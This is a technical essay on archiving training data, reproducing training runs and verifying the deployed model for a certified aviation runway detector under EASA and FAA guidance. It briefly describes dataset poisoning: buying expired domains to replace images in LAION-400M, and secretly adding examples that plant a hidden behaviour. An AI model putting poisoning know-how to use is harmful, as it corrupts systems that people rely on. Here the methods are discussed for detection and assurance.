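The FAA has handled a real application, a Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes and replaced a computationally intensive algorithm. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The process began with a white paper covering the network's design and operational design domain, the datasets and how Collins collected and curated them, the training procedure and tools, and the test results.

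The FAA and Collins recorded the agreed means of compliance in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle a new certification question within one project. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. Although the network was only one part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax the assurance requirements.

Even the FAA, which prefers evidence about the product, received a description of the training data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins described the datasets, but they do not mention a duty to archive them. If Collins trained the network on the outputs of the old algorithm, as developers commonly do when a network replaces an algorithm, it can use that algorithm to produce correct answers for any input. It could then keep the algorithm and a list of inputs instead of a large set of labels. The runway team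 lacks this option because no such algorithm exists for photographs of runways.

In practice the two positions overlap. EASA also requires tests of the deployed model's performance, stability and robustness, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues it prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training environment. The difference matters most for raw recordings and data preparation tools, which CM-01 covers but the FAA's six characteristics do not clearly require. A developer seeking approval from both EASA and the FAA would have to keep everything CM-01 covers.

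Another option is to rely less on both kinds of evidence. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assessed run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor checks the component during operation and a simpler backup takes over if something looks wrong. For the runway detector, a monitor could compare the marked corners with the runway's position in a navigation database and blank the display if they disagreed. This would limit the harm from some errors but would not help engineers find what caused them.

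### Whether independent tests are enough

If a model performs well on test data that it has never seen, it may seem unnecessary to keep the data it learned from. How far such tests can go depends on their number. Suppose the detector marks the runway correctly throughout 200 test approaches. If the true chance of failure on an approach is *p*, the chance of *n* independent approaches without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the usual upper limit at 95% confidence:

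*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

For 200 approaches the limit is 1.5%, or about one failure in 67. The thousands of photographs taken during those approaches add little evidence, because neighbouring frames tend to succeed or fail together. To support a claim of at most one failure in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 approaches without a failure. Few developers can run that many tests, so most need other evidence about rare failures.

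Archived training data lets engineers look for specific weaknesses, such as a lack of wet runways or a group of wrong labels, that a few hundred test approaches might miss. This evidence is useful, but nobody has a good way to convert it into a failure rate.

The word "independent" causes another difficulty, since the team cannot show that its existing test data is independent of the training data without knowing what the training data contained. The team can avoid this problem by freezing the weights and then recording new approaches at airports it has not used before. None of those photographs can have been in the training set, or in the older set used to train the downloaded image model. For measuring performance, a fresh test set is probably the best argument against keeping everything, but it does not help with repairs.

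### What an archive makes possible

A team that keeps the original data can check for overlap between training and test sets at any time. Comparing file hashes finds identical copies but misses a photograph that someone has cropped or saved again. Perceptual hashes help find these altered copies. They are short codes that change little when an image changes little, so a program can flag pairs whose codes differ in only a few digits. An ordinary computer can compare 48,000 training photographs with 6,000 test photographs, or 288 million pairs, in minutes. An engineer then has to look at the flagged pairs, because photographs from two separate approaches to the same runway can also look alike.

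Such overlap occurs even in well-known datasets. Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler reported in 2020 that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard image recognition benchmark, had duplicates in its training set. For CIFAR-100, a related benchmark, the figure was 10%. Each test set has 10,000 images, so about 330 in CIFAR-10 and 1,000 in CIFAR-100 were not fair tests of how well models handled new images. Researchers had used both benchmarks for about a decade by then, and Barz and Denzler could find the duplicates only because the training images were still available.

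An archive also helps explain failures. Suppose crews report that the detector places the corners too far left on wet runways in low sun. Engineers can reproduce the error without training data by running the frozen model on recorded frames. To find the cause, they search the archive for similar photographs. If there are none, they need to collect some. If there are 300 and an annotator mistook reflections for runway edges in half of them, they need to correct the labels. If all 300 are labelled correctly, the fault may lie in the network's design or in the conversion to the aircraft's processor. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the traceability that EASA asks for as a way to find the root causes of anomalies.

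To repair the fault, the team usually needs the rest of the data. If it has kept only the 150 corrected photographs, it can train the existing weights further on those, but the model may then get worse at approaches it used to handle well. With the full set, the team can correct the labels and train again on everything. Some of the difference between the old and new weights would come from the training run itself, which does not always repeat exactly.

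Accident investigators may need the training data many years later. EASA asks for recordings of the component's operation partly for their benefit. The recordings can show what the camera captured and what the detector displayed, but investigators may also want to know whether the training data covered those conditions, as the developer claimed. A document from the time of approval might list 2,000 approaches in haze. Investigators could see how thick the haze was if they had the photographs.

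Keeping part of the data preserves some of these possibilities:

| Task | Test set only | Hashes and metadata of all data | Full archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure performance again | Yes | No | Yes |
| Find identical files in training and test sets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Find near-identical images | No | Only with perceptual hashes made earlier | Yes |
| Check whether training covered a condition | No | If someone recorded that condition | Yes |
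| Find wrong labels | In the test set | No | Yes |
| Correct the data and retrain | No | No | Yes |

The middle option needs almost no storage. Perceptual hashes of 64 bits each for all 60,000 photographs take up less than half a megabyte. But the team has to compute them and record the metadata while it still has the photographs.

### Cost, privacy and licences

Cost is a weak reason to delete the runway detector's data. If archive storage costs $1 per terabyte per month, keeping all 54 terabytes of recordings for 25 years would cost about $16,000 per copy, which could easily be less than the cost of three test flights. This estimate excludes charges for retrieving the data or moving it to new media.

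Archiving everything is harder to justify for a car maker whose test fleet has recorded 50 petabytes. At the same price, each copy would cost $600,000 a year, or $15 million over 25 years, and engineers would have to maintain the index and access controls throughout. The company has good reason to archive only the data selected for training, the full test set and a sample of the rest.

Privacy can be a stricter limit on archiving. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires, and gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. Approach photographs rarely show an identifiable person, but street scenes contain faces and number plates, and a medical scan with its metadata may identify a patient.

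An organisation can refuse erasure if EU or national law obliges it to keep the data, so it matters whether a rule covers data or only documents. The AI Act clearly requires a manufacturer to keep documentation for ten years, but gives it a weaker case for keeping a particular patient's scan. EASA's concept paper is guidance, so it probably would not count as a legal obligation on its own. The manufacturer may have other grounds for refusing, such as the defence of legal claims or the rules for scientific research, and would need legal advice on each.

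A team can prepare its archive for requests to delete personal data. If it blurs faces and number plates before the first training run, the archived version contains much less personal data and is still the version the model learned from. If it encrypts each patient's files with a separate key, it can later make those files unreadable in every backup by destroying the key.

After erasing a file, the team can keep its line in the dataset's manifest and note the date and reason. Anyone can then see that one file out of 60,000 is gone and check that the others are unchanged. If the file's hash can still be linked to a person, the hash may itself count as personal data, and the team would have to replace it with a neutral number. Erasing the file does not change the existing weights. Whether the person can also demand changes to the model depends on whether the weights still contain personal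 data, which varies by model.

Licences and contracts can also require deletion. A hospital may share scans on condition that the manufacturer destroys its copies when the study ends, and an airport may allow filming for a single project. Some public datasets are licensed for research only, which can rule out using them in a commercial product however long the team keeps the files. A retention period is easier to negotiate before collection starts than when the product is ready for approval. If a supplier insists on deletion, the team can at least exclude that supplier's data from the test set, which it will need again for every later release.

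### Data that has disappeared

Some teams no longer have their training data because they never stored a copy. Many large image datasets consist of web addresses and captions, and each user must download the images. Over time, some addresses stop working and others lead to a different image. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could exploit this. By buying expired web domains for $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in the LAION-400M dataset in 2022, or about 40,000 images. A team that has stored a hash of every image it used can detect such replacements, but it cannot recover the original images from the hashes.

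Publishers also withdraw datasets. LAION-5B, from the German non-profit LAION, listed 5.85 billion pairs of image addresses and captions. LAION took it offline in December 2023 after a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that it linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed.

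A developer that had trained on the original dataset could not lawfully keep the illegal images for reproducibility. It could keep a list of what it had deleted and record that the cleaned version is a different dataset. Although the two versions are nearly the same size, models trained on them have different lineages.

Withdrawing a dataset can also make datasets derived from it harder to trace. In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, which had offensive labels and images too small for people to check easily. The CIFAR benchmarks, which are subsets of that collection, remain available, but developers can no longer consult the official parent dataset to trace a CIFAR image to its origin.

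How much lost training data a team can recover depends on what else it kept. Suppose the runway team loses its 60,000 selected photographs but still has the original recordings and the manifest. It can run the selection script again and compare the hashes of the results with the manifest. If 58,700 match, the team knows which 1,300 are missing and can look for them on old training servers or at the annotation company. Without the manifest, the script might produce 60,000 plausible photographs, but nobody could tell whether they were the right ones. In that case, the team should give the dataset a new identifier and describe it as a reconstruction.

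If the recordings have gone too, little of the training data can be recovered from the model. A network with 25 million weights of four bytes each takes up 100 megabytes, while the photographs took up 300 gigabytes, so the weights cannot hold more than a small part of the information. Statistical tests can only estimate the probability that a given photograph was in the training set, and they require someone to have the photograph already.

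Documents are easier to replace than data. When a component must meet a higher assurance level than before, EASA lets developers reverse-engineer missing or inadequate life-cycle data. The runway team could reconstruct a description of its preprocessing from the surviving code, or write down labelling rules after interviewing the annotators. But if the photographs no longer existed, the team could only guess at the weather they showed.

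The team might instead ask to treat the old model like one bought from a vendor, for which EASA's data management objectives cover only a new test set. But EASA then expects the vendor's documentation to supply much of the evidence about training, and a team that has lost its data may have little documentation either. The team would also have to fly new approaches to build the test set, so it may be better off recording enough of them to train a new model too.

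## Whether retraining can reproduce the same model

Suppose the runway team has archived all the photographs, labels, code, settings and seeds behind a release. Five years later, an engineer retrains the detector from the archive on a new server. The run finishes without errors, but the new weights file has a different hash from the old one. Whether the team has reproduced the model depends on how closely the two versions need to agree.

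### Three levels of agreement

The strictest target for retraining is bit-for-bit identical weights, which the team can check by comparing hashes of the old and new weights. A looser target is the same outputs within a tolerance. For example, the retrained detector might have to place every corner in every test photograph within two pixels of where the old one placed it. The loosest target is the same test scores, such as the share of test photographs with all four corners marked correctly.

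Two models with bit-identical weights give the same outputs and scores, provided the team runs both with the same software and hardware. Equal scores are much weaker evidence that two models are the same. If two detectors each mark 97% of 6,000 test photographs correctly, each gets 180 wrong. They might fail on the same 180 photographs or on two completely different sets, in which case the detectors differ on 360.

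| Target | How to check it | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact weights | Compare two hashes | Nothing in the weights |
| Same outputs within a tolerance | Compare outputs for each test photograph | Outputs for photographs outside the test set |
| Same test scores | Compare two averages | Which photographs the model gets wrong |

Retraining on different hardware can also produce a different model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could check every step. The paper distinguishes determinism, where a computation gives the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same result on different hardware too. The deterministic modes of common training frameworks offer only determinism. An aircraft can stay in service for longer than a particular graphics processor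 (GPU) is sold, so a team that relies on determinism alone may eventually have no machine on which to repeat its run.

### Why the same recipe can give different weights

Most of the trouble comes from rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, the numbers that this format can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

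(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is therefore non-associative, meaning the result can depend on which numbers the computer adds first. The discrepancies in training are usually much smaller than in this example and affect only the last digit or so. But training consists largely of long sums, both inside the network and when the program averages gradients over a batch.

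A GPU divides such a sum among thousands of threads that run at the same time. In many routines, each thread adds its part to a shared total when it finishes, an operation called atomic addition. The hardware stops threads from overwriting each other but doesn't control the order in which they add, so the rounding can change from one run to the next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, identifies changes in the order of addition as the typical cause of nondeterminism in training.

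There are several other sources of variation, and the team has to control each one separately.

| Source | What varies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Initial weights of the final layer, order of photographs, random cropping | Set and record every seed |
| Random number generator | The same seed gives different numbers on another processor or library | Compute each number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence |
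| Data loading | Parallel loading processes finish in a different order | Use one process, or restore the order afterwards |
| Number of GPUs | Photographs fall into different batches | Fix the order of the data independently of the machines |
| Choice of algorithm | The library times several algorithms and picks the fastest | Allow only deterministic algorithms |
| Parallel sums | Order of additions | Fix the order |
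| Hardware and compiler | *a* × *b* + *c* may be rounded once or twice; some processors treat tiny numbers as zero | Keep the hardware and compiler, or enforce one convention everywhere |

A seed controls only the deliberate randomness in training. According to NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, several common GPU routines are nondeterministic by default, so gradients can differ slightly between runs even with a fixed seed. Developers can switch to deterministic versions, but training then runs somewhat slower. Riach (2019) explained in *Determinism in Deep Learning*, a talk at an NVIDIA conference, that reproducibility also requires keeping the same number and type of GPUs, the same distribution of work among them, and the same versions of the driver, framework and NVIDIA's libraries. The driver version and exact GPU model therefore belong in the runway team's training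 record.

### How training magnifies rounding errors

The one-weight model from the start shows when small differences disappear. Starting weights of 0 and 1 gave final weights of 0.52 and 1.06, so two training steps reduced the gap between the runs from 1 to 0.54. How one step changes a small gap depends on the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight changes:

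new gap ≈ (1 − step size × curvature) × old gap

In this model the curvature is *x*². With a step size of 0.1, a step on the example with *x* = 1 multiplies the gap by 0.9, and a step on the example with *x* = 2 multiplies it by 0.6. Every step shrinks the gap, so the effect of a rounding error shrinks toward zero.

In a deep network the curvature is negative in some directions, where the factor in brackets is greater than 1 and the gap grows. If it grew by 1% per step, a gap of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would reach 1 after about 2,150 steps. With 48,000 training photographs in batches of 32, the runway team takes 1,500 steps per pass through the data, so this would happen during the second pass. Real growth is less regular, but experiments show that it can be faster.

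Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 with every source of randomness fixed. Then they trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by 10.42 points after three. By the end of training, both had settled at about 90%.

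The researchers trained 100 models that were identical at the start except for a one-bit change to one weight. On average, two of the trained models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. When the researchers varied the initial weights, data order, augmentation and low-level library behaviour together, the figure was 10.7%. Fixing three of these four sources would therefore barely have reduced the disagreement. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the figures were 20.6% and 20.7%.

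As the one-weight example suggests, a one-bit change altered none of the linear models' test predictions. A single hidden layer was enough to make training unstable.

These networks started from random weights, whereas the runway detector starts from a fixed set of pretrained weights, which may make its runs vary less. One of Summers and Dinneen's experiments suggests that the benefit could be small. When they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. The variation fell only gradually as they kept the runs identical for longer. The runway team would have to measure the effect on its own detector.

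### What researchers found when they repeated training runs

*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 901 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 84% did not know, or were not sure, that software and hardware alone could cause variation between training runs.

The same researchers measured that variation by training an image network 16 times on CIFAR-100, with the same seeds, software versions and GPU model. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, while accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. Scores for a single class naturally vary more because it has far fewer test images than the whole set, but a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would still have missed a difference of 52 points.

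*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared several types of hardware. With all seeds fixed, repeated runs of a 50-layer network on ImageNet averaged 76.60% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, but pairs of these models disagreed on 14.68% of the test images. When the researchers removed the variation from hardware and software but let the seeds vary, the disagreement was 14.89%.

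Accuracy also varied more for individual classes than overall. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation for the most variable class was up to 23 times the overall figure. In a set of celebrity portraits, groups with few positive examples in the training data had the least stable error rates. The runway detector's error rates could be similarly unstable in haze or low sun if only a few hundred of its 60,000 photographs show those conditions.

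Google's tensor processing units, which are deterministic by design, removed the variation between runs with identical inputs, but the order of the data still affected the results. This happened even when the researchers put all 50,000 training images into one batch. Shuffling the images should then have made no difference mathematically, because the program adds up the same gradients in any order. But the order changed the rounding, so the resulting models gave different predictions.

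Testing may not reveal every difference between training runs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues at Google call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. These models can still behave differently in use, because the training data does not determine which of several possible patterns a model relies on.

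The researchers looked for such differences with stress tests, which check properties that matter in use but may not be covered by an ordinary test set. According to CLN Stat, a newsletter on laboratory medicine, they examined 50 models trained by the same process and found underspecification in systems that classify images of retinas and skin. For the runway detector, a stress test could use photographs taken through a scratched windscreen. One training run might produce a detector that relies mainly on the painted markings, while another might produce one that relies on the edges of the pavement. Both could score 97% on ordinary photographs but score very differently on photographs of a runway with worn paint.

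### What deterministic training costs

Since then, developers have shown that bit-exact training is possible even for large models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes it as a tractable engineering problem. The paper's remaining questions are which parts of the process need to be bit-exact and how much overhead that adds. The overhead depends mainly on whether results have to match on one type of machine or on many.

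To make training repeatable on one type of machine, the developer mostly has to replace routines that add numbers in a varying order. Zhuang and colleagues measured how much GPU time this adds for ten common image networks on three types of GPU. MobileNet, a network designed for phones, took 1% longer, while the worst of the ten took about twice as long. In a separate test, the worst case was a small network with large filters on an older GPU, which took about seven and a half times as long. Later systems suggest that careful engineering can reduce the slowdown. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic routines for both training and use, with minimal overhead. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for running trained models whose deterministic matrix multiplication reached 95–98% of the standard library's speed on one generation of NVIDIA GPUs.

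Matching results on different hardware takes more work. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) describes an open-source library from Microsoft Research that rounds the result of every basic operation, such as a division or a logarithm, to the nearest representable value and performs longer calculations in a fixed order.

Adding numbers in a fixed order still allows parallel computing, because a network performs many separate sums at once. Xie and colleagues give the example of a layer in ResNet-50, a widely used image network, that needs 802,816 independent sums for one image. An NVIDIA A100 GPU has 6,912 cores, so there are enough sums for every core to compute its own from beginning to end. The library supports only 32-bit numbers so far, because lower-precision arithmetic differs between chips and has no common standard.

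Gensyn's RepOps library also fixes the order of operations. *Verde* (2025) reports that an early version produced matching results on different hardware, but only for programs that run on a single GPU. Donaghy and colleagues extended the approach to six servers with eight GPUs each and trained a model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone with the published data and checkpoints can repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit.

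Partly because of the slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues trained their model on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model had used, and their model scored lower on standard tests.

| Approach | Results match on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic library setting, Summers and Dinneen | The same machine | About 15% slower |
| Deterministic settings, Zhuang and colleagues | The same type of GPU | 1–111% more GPU time for ten common networks |
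| *DeepSeek-V4* | Repeated runs on the same system | "Minimal", no figure |
| Xie and colleagues | Different processors and GPUs | Mild, no figure |
| *Verde* | Different hardware, one GPU at a time | Up to four times the training time for a small language model |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | 5 to 12 times slower |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different networks, hardware and baselines. The slowdown also matters less for a small model than for a large one. If the runway detector normally trains in ten hours on one GPU, a twelvefold slowdown means five days. That is acceptable for a single run on which a release depends, but training dozens of candidates at that speed would be a burden. The team might therefore explore with the fast routines and use the slow ones only for candidates that could become a release.

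The weights also depend on which reproducible library the team uses. RepDL combines multiplication and addition into one operation that rounds once, while RepOps keeps them separate and rounds twice, so the two libraries would give different weights even though each works across different hardware. The team therefore has to archive the exact library and make sure that someone can adapt it to future processors without changing its arithmetic.

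### What goes wrong when the recipe is incomplete

Recent attempts to repeat published work suggest that missing information can cause larger differences than rounding. In *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software*, Ravi, Goel and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce TRUNK, an image classifier made of small networks arranged in a tree. They had the published code and weights, and one of them was TRUNK's principal author.

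The published weights reproduced the published scores on all three test datasets, but retraining was less successful. On a set of handwritten characters, the published training scripts produced a model with 63.62% accuracy, compared with 85.77% for the original model. The scripts had left out the step that builds the tree. After the researchers added it, accuracy rose to 84.30%, but the tree still differed from the original tree.

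The training settings for CIFAR-10 were missing. After trying several alternatives, Ravi and colleagues reached 81.53% accuracy, about ten points below the original. When they repeated this run with the same seed and settings on a different A100 GPU, accuracy fell to 79.72% and the program built a different tree, so the two networks differed in structure as well as weights.

Training decisions can also go undocumented even when the set of files is complete. Tran and Dang (2026) wrote a new training framework, described in *Numbat*, and used it to retrain a well-known type of object detector. Their first attempt stalled for 43 passes at about a fifth of the target score, without crashing or reporting an error. They found ten differences between their training process and the original. For example, the original program limited the size of the gradients at every step, but this rule was in the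 code, not the settings file.

To find the differences, Tran and Dang compared the two programs at several levels, from single operations up to the finished model. They also ran the original program for 30 passes on their own machine and recorded its progress. During the full run, a monitor checked every ten minutes whether the new model had fallen more than 20% below that record. The finished detector scored 0.4956 on the standard measure; the published score was 0.502.

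The runway team could use the same method if its original framework no longer ran on any available machine. The result would probably meet the target of similar test scores. But Tran and Dang do not report how often their detector and the original agree on individual images, and the experiments with repeated runs give little reason to expect close agreement.

### What EASA expects of the learning process

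EASA asks developers to show that their learning process is stable and repeatable. Its concept paper lists the challenges that its guidance addresses, including the random origins of a learned component's behaviour and the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is error that remains because the model is too simple or otherwise unsuited to the task. Variance is how much the learned function changes when the training data or the training run changes.

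A requirement about variance concerns how much training runs differ, not whether they differ at all. Bit-exact training alone would not meet it, because the runway team could use a fixed seed and deterministic routines to produce the same weights every time, even if training were so unstable that another seed would give a much worse detector.

To test stability, the team can train the detector ten times with different seeds, and a few more times after leaving out some of the photographs or adding small labelling errors. It should then examine the results for each part of the operational design domain. Suppose each detector misplaces a corner in between 2.8% and 3.1% of all the test photographs, but the rate in haze varies from 4% to 11%. The overall rate looks stable, but the process does not reliably produce a detector that works in haze, so the team needs more photographs of haze or a different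 design.

The team still has to choose one of the ten models for release. It should choose using the validation set, because picking the model with the best test score makes that score too optimistic. It should also report the range of test scores for all ten, so that a reviewer can see whether the released model is typical of the process or unusually good.

Averaging the outputs of several models also reduces the variation. Summers and Dinneen found that single models disagreed with each other on 10.7% of test images, averages of two models on 6.9%, and averages of ten on 2.9%. But running ten networks takes about ten times as much computing, which is a drawback on an aircraft. Averaging one model's outputs over several shifted or mirrored copies of each image also reduced disagreement without extra training, but it too requires more computing each time the model runs.

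Developers can use the same set of runs to decide what counts as a successful reproduction. If ten runs with different seeds score between 96.9% and 97.2%, a later run that scores 97.0% is consistent with the original process. A score of 95% suggests that something in the data, code or environment has changed.

### Whether certification needs bit-exact retraining

A bit-exact rebuild matters for ordinary airborne software because it ties the executable to source code that reviewers have read. Reviewers can't work out how the detector will behave by reading 60,000 photographs and a training script. Most evidence about its behaviour comes from tests of the trained weights, so those weights have to be preserved exactly.

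If the team has archived the frozen weights and their hash, it can rebuild the deployed detector and repeat every test on the original model without retraining. Certification therefore does not generally need bit-exact retraining, and the team can meet EASA's request for a stable process without it. Whether converting the weights into the deployed model preserves the function is a separate question.

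However, bit-exact retraining can show that the training record is complete. In the earlier example of undeclared dependencies, the training data still contained old crops after the brightness function changed, although the record pointed to the new code. A second run from the archive would create new crops. Comparing hashes would then reveal the mistake if training was otherwise deterministic, but comparing scores could miss it because the second run might reach almost the same score.

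The best time for this check is just before release, while the team still has the original machine and the people who know how to use it. An engineer should start from a clean copy of the archive, because a run in the working folder could use files that nobody archived. If the hashes match, the archive contains everything needed to produce those weights on that machine. The check requires one extra training run, which is reasonable for a model of this size.

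If the hashes differ, checkpoints help to find the cause. Each checkpoint must include the weights, the state of the training algorithm, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. For a network with 25 million weights, each checkpoint takes up roughly 200 megabytes, so saving one every 100 steps over 30,000 steps requires about 60 gigabytes. An engineer can then find the first checkpoint that differs and repeat only the 100 steps before it.

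In some later situations, archived weights are not enough.

Suppose the team repairs a defect by correcting 150 labels for wet runways and retraining. Before changing the labels, it can repeat the original run and check that the weights match. If they do, any change in the next run comes from the new labels and not from an updated driver or a missing file. Determinism also helps engineers find faults in the training software. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) cites reports of hundreds of bugs in the major frameworks and notes that variation between runs can make such bugs extremely difficult to detect.

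Even when training is deterministic, the one-bit experiment implies that correcting the label on a single photograph of a wet runway can change the model's output on many unrelated photographs. To find out whether the correction helps, the team should train several models with the old labels and several with the new ones, using different seeds, and compare the average performance of the two groups. It then has to test the model it intends to release, including on photographs that the old release handled correctly.

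A customer who retrains a model on the dataset its supplier claims to have used, and gets a similar score, has not confirmed that the supplier used only that data. A few secretly added examples can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour without noticeably changing the score. Donaghy and colleagues argue that methods which give only a probability of correct training could miss such additions. A bit-exact repetition of the training would reveal them, but the supplier has to plan for one before training starts and has to share the data.

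**Recovering lost weights.** If the weights are lost but their hash survives, a bit-exact training run can restore them, and the team can check the result against the hash. If the hashes match, the earlier test results still apply. If they differ, the team has a new model and must repeat the tests, even if the overall score is the same. The team can easily avoid this by keeping several copies of a 100-megabyte file in different places.

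## Whether the deployed function is the one that was trained

The runway team can preserve its trained weights exactly, but the aircraft runs a compiled program that another team built from them. The test scores described so far were measured on the model in the training software. To rely on those scores, the team has to show that the program in the aircraft computes the same function, or one close enough.

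### A complete specification and a complete set of answers

As noted earlier, a frozen network's structure and weights specify its function completely, once the team has also fixed the rules of arithmetic.

Engineers cannot test the formula on every possible photograph. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers between 0 and 255, so the number of possible images has more than two million digits. Ordinary software also has too many inputs to test one by one, but engineers can usually reason about many of them together by reading the source code. If the altitude program warns the crew whenever the deviation exceeds 200 feet, a reader knows what it will do at 201 feet and at 5,000. A reader cannot predict the formula's outputs in this way from its 25 million weights.

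Version control can secure the specification, but engineers can learn the outputs only from tests, which cover one image at a time, or from mathematical proofs, which can cover some sets of images.

### What can change on the way to the aircraft

Engineers often draw a neural network as a computational graph, a diagram of operations and the data that flows between them. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes this graph from its implementation. The graph has one mathematical meaning, but the result of running it depends on the software libraries, the hardware and the number format. According to the report, moving a model between training frameworks can alone change its behaviour.

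| Step | What the tools do | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Removing training functions | Delete gradients, turn weights into constants, switch some layers to their in-use behaviour | Outputs, if a layer stays in training mode |
| Export | Translate each operation into a format that other tools can read | Default settings, treatment of image edges, encoding of the input |
| Graph optimisation | Merge neighbouring operations, compute constants in advance | Rounding |
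| Quantisation | Replace 32-bit numbers with shorter ones | Weights and intermediate results |
| Pruning | Remove weights that contribute little, often with more training afterwards | The function itself |
| Code generation | Write source code for each operation | Order of additions, approximations of functions such as exponentials |
| Compilation | Translate the code into processor instructions | When the processor rounds intermediate results |

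Mistakes during export can be hard to see. Many image networks add a border of zeros before they apply a filter. Suppose the training framework adds it on all four sides, but the aircraft's software adds it only at the bottom and right. The operation is called a convolution in both, and the weights are identical, but every feature in the image moves slightly. The detector might then place all its corners a few pixels off. Cima and colleagues suggest converting the result back, if the conversion works in both directions, and comparing its graph with the original.

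Quantisation changes the numbers deliberately. A simple version divides the range of values, from α to β, into equal steps and rounds each value to the nearest one. With *n* bits, the step size is:

*s* = (β − α) / (2ⁿ − 1)

If the program stores weights between −1 and 1 as 8-bit integers, the step size *s* is 2/255, or about 0.0078. A weight of 0.3 is 38.25 steps from zero, so the program stores 38, which represents 0.298.

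The values that pass between layers also need a range, and these values vary with the photograph. Dynamic quantisation calculates the range for each new input, which takes extra computing. Static quantisation fixes it beforehand from a sample of representative photographs. If the runway team's sample has no photographs taken in low sun, glare could produce values outside the fixed range, and the program would clip them to the limits of that range. The sample therefore affects the deployed function, so the team has to put it under configuration management, like the training data.

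Cima and colleagues cite a pruning experiment that removed about 30% of the arithmetic from an image network, and the network's error rate on CIFAR-10 went from 6.75% to 6.60%. As with repeated training runs, similar average error rates do not show that two models make the same mistakes. If pruning or quantisation needs extra training, the report recommends doing it before the final tests of the trained model, so that those tests cover the altered version.

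The software that runs the model can also change the function it computes. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), most deployment frameworks interpret the model at run time and distribute the work among the available accelerators. They may quantise some matrix multiplications on the fly to suit one of those accelerators. Two computers with the same model file could therefore compute slightly different functions.

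### EASA's objectives for implementation

Under EASA's 2024 concept paper, the team should capture a description of the final trained model, validate it, and build the deployed model from it. The team also has to set requirements for the implementation, including how far the deployed model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. Five objectives then cover the conversion of the trained model into the deployed one, and the result.

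| Objective | What EASA expects | In the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| IMP-04 | Identify each transformation after training, validate its effect and identify the tools and hardware it needs | List the exporter, quantiser and their versions; check each step |
| IMP-05 | Develop the deployed model under suitable software or hardware assurance | Apply DO-178C to the generated code |
| IMP-06 | Verify that the transformations have not harmed the model's defined properties | Check accuracy and stability against the agreed tolerances |
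| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the deployed model | Compare mathematical libraries, frameworks and processors |
| IMP-08 | Measure the deployed model's performance on the test data | Run the 6,000 test photographs through it |

EASA allows developers to change the arithmetic or use faster convolution algorithms at this stage, as long as the model's behaviour and performance stay within tolerance. An optimisation that affects them has to go back to the learning process to be verified. IMP-07 does not apply if the developers verify all the model's properties on the target platform.

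IMP-05 is hardest to meet on a graphics processor (GPU). EASA considers existing guidance sufficient for several types of conventional chip, but says the guidance does not account for the complex interference and non-deterministic pipelining of GPUs. As of 2024, EASA had not yet developed the guidance that a team needs if it chooses a GPU for the aircraft.

The exporter or the code generator could insert an error into the airborne program. DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process if they don't verify its output. The runway team can avoid qualifying the exporter by verifying its output, which is one reason to have a readable model description between the exporter and the code generator.

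### How close the two models need to be

Cima and colleagues set out several conditions that a transformation could satisfy. The strongest requires equal outputs for every possible input, so that everything true of the trained model is true of the deployed one. A weaker condition allows the outputs to differ by a small amount on each input. An even weaker one requires the outputs to be close only on average, over the inputs expected in service. Developers can also require only that a particular property is preserved, such as an error rate below 3%.

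The average difference between the trained and deployed models can be small even when they differ greatly in the cases that matter most. If the deployed detector moved a corner by 40 pixels in one frame out of 10,000 and matched the trained model in all the others, the average difference would be only 0.004 pixels.

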